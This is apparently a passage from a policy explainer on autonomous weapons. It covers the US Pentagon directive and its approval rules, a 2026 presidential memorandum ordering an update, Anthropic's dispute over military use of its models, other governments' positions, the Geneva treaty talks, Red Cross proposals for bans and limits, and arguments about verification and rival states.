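|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship the crew chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from a salvo of missiles | No | It defends people against objects, and an operator can stop it |
| Supervised gun that protects an unmanned boat from drones | No | A separate exemption covers the defence of unmanned vehicles |
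| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | No | It uses no physical force and targets only objects |
| Supervised sentry gun that selects people | Yes | The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only objects as targets |
| Drone that searches a valley for any tank | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not defending a base or vehicle |
| Mine that waits for a submarine | The directive does not apply | It excludes mines |

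The last row is odd because a mine like CAPTOR works with less supervision than most weapons in the table. The Pentagon has separate rules for mines.

Existing weapons can also need approval. If the Pentagon wanted to update the software of a semi-autonomous drone so that it selected its own targets, the drone would need both approvals. An approved weapon needs new approvals if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside the original approval. Commanders may not avoid these approvals by using a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the separate requirements for testing and human judgement still apply.

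The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not aim for the lowest possible risk, and it gives no number for what is acceptable.

Officials often describe US practice in stronger terms. A defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and Admiral Cooper said during the Iran campaign that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. Both statements may have accurately described how American forces were operating. But the Pentagon could field a weapon that made them false without breaking its own directive, as long as the weapon passed its tests and the senior officials approved it.

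The directive would also have done little to prevent the Minab strike. It is meant to stop a weapon from attacking something its commander did not choose. At Minab, planners chose the building, and missiles that need no senior review hit it.

### The order to update the directive

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that.

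The deadline was 3 September. News coverage in mid-September still referred to the 2023 text, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished a new one. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so part of the new policy may never become public.

The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI and gives only a rough idea of what the updated directive should contain. The directive should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The systems must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition does not require moral judgement.

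The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "appropriate human oversight" only to accuse America's competitors of neglecting it. Its section on accountability makes commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention targeting. Pentagon officials could therefore weaken the 2023 standard without contradicting the president's instructions, though none of these passages orders them to.

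Congress could make the standard harder to change by writing it into law. In June 2026, a Senate committee drafted a definition of human judgement for the 2027 defence bill. The definition would take effect only if both houses kept it in the final bill and that bill became law. It would then outlast a change of defence secretary, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself. But it would fix in law a standard that is mostly about means of control.

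### Limits set by a supplier

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic set stricter limits on military use of its models than the government did. In early 2026 the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Defence officials insisted on "any lawful use", which includes autonomous weapons because no American law bans them.

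If people really make every decision to fire, the Pentagon would seem to lose little by accepting the limit on weapons. The officials' better argument was that an army cannot easily plan when a supplier may object in the middle of a war. Anthropic's better argument was that a developer may know more than its customer about how its model fails.

NSPM-11 favours the government's side of this argument without naming the company. It instructs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

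The memorandum is clearer about a switch that turns a system off than about a contract that forbids certain uses. A model trained to refuse certain requests falls somewhere between the two, because the refusal comes from the software itself. Still, a supplier that wants to keep its military contracts now has a strong reason not to insist on its own limits. The Pentagon's rules therefore matter more, because companies are less likely to add restrictions to them.

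### Where other governments stand

Britain announced in 2022 that it opposed AI weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" over their life cycle. That involvement can include design and testing, so the standard doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews a particular strike, even though it sounds stronger than the American one. Britain has argued that existing international law is sufficient. In October 2026 it did not join a statement led by Ireland that called for treaty negotiations, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

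China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition is very narrow, covering only weapons that people cannot stop once they have started and that can learn by themselves in ways their makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little. It would not cover a drone that searches for tanks and has an abort function.

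Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In Geneva it cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Israel also opposed a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's summary.

Ukraine is testing weapons that select their own targets but officially does not field them. A country in Ukraine's position has reason to want rules that restrain Russia, but also to avoid rules that only Ukraine would follow.

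Britain, China and Ukraine have all endorsed some form of human involvement, at different points between a weapon's design and its firing. Their statements are hard to compare with practice because none of these governments publishes records of how its reviewers decide.

### What states decided in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block any agreement. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Members then had to decide at a conference in November whether to start negotiating a treaty.

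Support for negotiations had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them members of the convention. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. The Ireland-led group proposed 25 days of talks over three sessions in 2027. JURIST reported that, during the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

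Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, with each state imposing its own controls in line with the law of war. Russia raised procedural objections and was still holding up the talks on the last scheduled day, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026).

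*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had suggested alternatives to two terms: "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument" for "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Overnight, treaty supporters accepted an "instrument" that would mix binding and non-binding elements.

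At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still called on states to negotiate and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and bases some of the account on what delegates said in the corridors about closed meetings. But other reports agree that the expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument by consensus. States will decide only at the end whether to make it binding.

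Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The head of an advocacy group said in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that it delayed action for two more years. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The result is closest to what the United States and Russia wanted. They gave up very little, because either can still block a binding text in 2028. The other side gained a mandate to write an instrument, which goes somewhat further than the previous mandate to formulate "elements" of one. The new mandate would matter if a government changed its mind, but otherwise it probably won't produce binding rules.

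States that want a treaty can also turn to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that a 2025 General Assembly resolution asked members of the convention to finish the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiation". Such resolutions are not binding. Willing states could also quickly write a treaty outside the convention, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 after the consensus process had produced only weak limits, but it would probably not bind Russia or the United States.

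### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes to prohibit two kinds outright:

- weapons whose effects are too unpredictable
- weapons that target people directly

For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the situations in which armies use them, and the area, duration and scale of that use.

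A ship's automatic gun would remain lawful under these rules. A radar-hunting weapon like the Harpy probably would too, if its operators kept it away from towns and limited its search to minutes. A drone that attacks anyone with the outline of an armed man would be illegal, even in an empty desert. Neither part of the proposal requires a person to approve each strike, and most of the control would come from limits people set before launch.

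The ban on targeting people is the biggest change from existing law, which allows attacks on enemy soldiers. The ban would not protect soldiers inside a tank, since the weapon would be targeting the vehicle. The best argument for the ban is practical, since a machine can recognise a tank much more easily than a surrender.

The expert group's December 2025 draft is considerably weaker. It prohibits autonomous weapons that armies cannot use in line with the law of war, but using such weapons is already unlawful. Its suggested measures come closer to the Red Cross's limits. Under them, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, and use it only against "military objects". Read literally, that last limit would rule out targeting people. But the measures are only recommendations, and a government that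 wanted an anti-personnel drone would surely read "military objects" differently.

Directive 3000.09 already includes limits on time and area. Unlike the Red Cross's position, it lets the commander set those limits and allows weapons that select people as targets if senior officials approve them.

### The case for and against binding rules

The main argument for a treaty is that existing law leaves too much open. One army may let its drones search a valley for 20 minutes and another for nine hours, and both can claim to be following the law. In an article on the need for new rules, the ICRC argues that new law would clarify how existing rules apply. In its advocacy paper, the ICRC adds that developers would know what they may build before they spend money on it.

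States disagree about what existing law requires, which makes Russia's position that this law is enough less persuasive. When Turkey accepted the expert group's wording, it recorded that several sentences containing "must" applied to each state only as far as its own obligations went. Governments that read the same sentence so differently will probably also disagree about whether a particular drone is lawful.

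The Red Cross also wants states to act before the weapons are common. It cites blinding laser weapons, which states banned in 1995 before armies had used them widely. The comparison is only partly fitting, because armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, whereas a drone that can find its own target is valuable where jamming cuts the pilot's link. Weapons that hunt for radars are also already common. There is more likely to be time to act on weapons that select people, because few armies are known to use them.

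The Red Cross makes a weaker argument when it points out that recent wars between technologically advanced forces have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reply to companies that promise humane wars. But most of the destruction came from artillery, bombs and missiles aimed at targets that people had approved, so the destruction is little evidence of whether autonomous weapons would be better or worse.

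#### Checking compliance

Verification is a serious problem for any treaty. Identical drones can carry different software, so an inspector could not tell from the outside whether a drone needs a pilot to mark a target or selects targets without one. Reading the code would help, but Turkey insisted that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data. Even if an inspector could read the code, the owner could replace it after the inspection.

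Battlefield evidence can partly make up for this. Investigators concluded that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had no pilot partly because it had no antennas. But a state could fit an unused antenna to hide that a drone has no pilot.

A rule can be useful even when compliance is hard to check. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and nobody can verify in advance that an army will not bomb hospitals. Such rules still guide the officers and engineers of states that mean to comply, and they give courts and allies a standard to apply afterwards. Verification matters more when a secret violation could decide a battle, because a government must then consider how much it would lose if its enemy cheated.

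Treaty negotiators could also choose rules that are easier to check. Inspectors could check a limit on flight time partly by measuring a drone's battery and fuel capacity. A ban on targeting people would be harder to verify by inspecting drones in a warehouse, though the target library recovered from a crashed drone could be strong evidence of a violation.

#### Losing to rivals who do not comply

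The White House memorandum asserts that competitors are using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It gives no examples, but the evidence from Zaporizhzhia supports the claim in Russia's case. If one army requires a pilot to choose each target and the other does not, heavy jamming will hurt the first army much more. That army may lose ground, and its soldiers may die, because it followed that requirement.

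The Red Cross lists the treaty banning anti-personnel mines among the successes of international law, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave it. They judged that mines would help them defend against Russia, which had never joined. The treaty has survived because most other members stayed, but the case suggests that states will abandon a weapons treaty when they feel threatened enough.

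Some rules on human control would weaken armed forces more than others. Requiring a person to approve every shot would leave ships nearly defenceless against a salvo of missiles, and the Red Cross is not asking for such a rule. A ban on weapons that select people as targets would be a greater disadvantage in a war like Ukraine's, where drones attack individual soldiers, than in a naval war. Limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate would affect the United States less than most countries, because its directive already includes them in some form.

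For those limits, the United States therefore objects mainly to being legally bound. The objection has some merit, since the technology changes quickly and the Pentagon can revise a directive much faster than states can amend a treaty. But rivals have little reason to rely on a limit that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself, and the United States has no more reason to rely on theirs.
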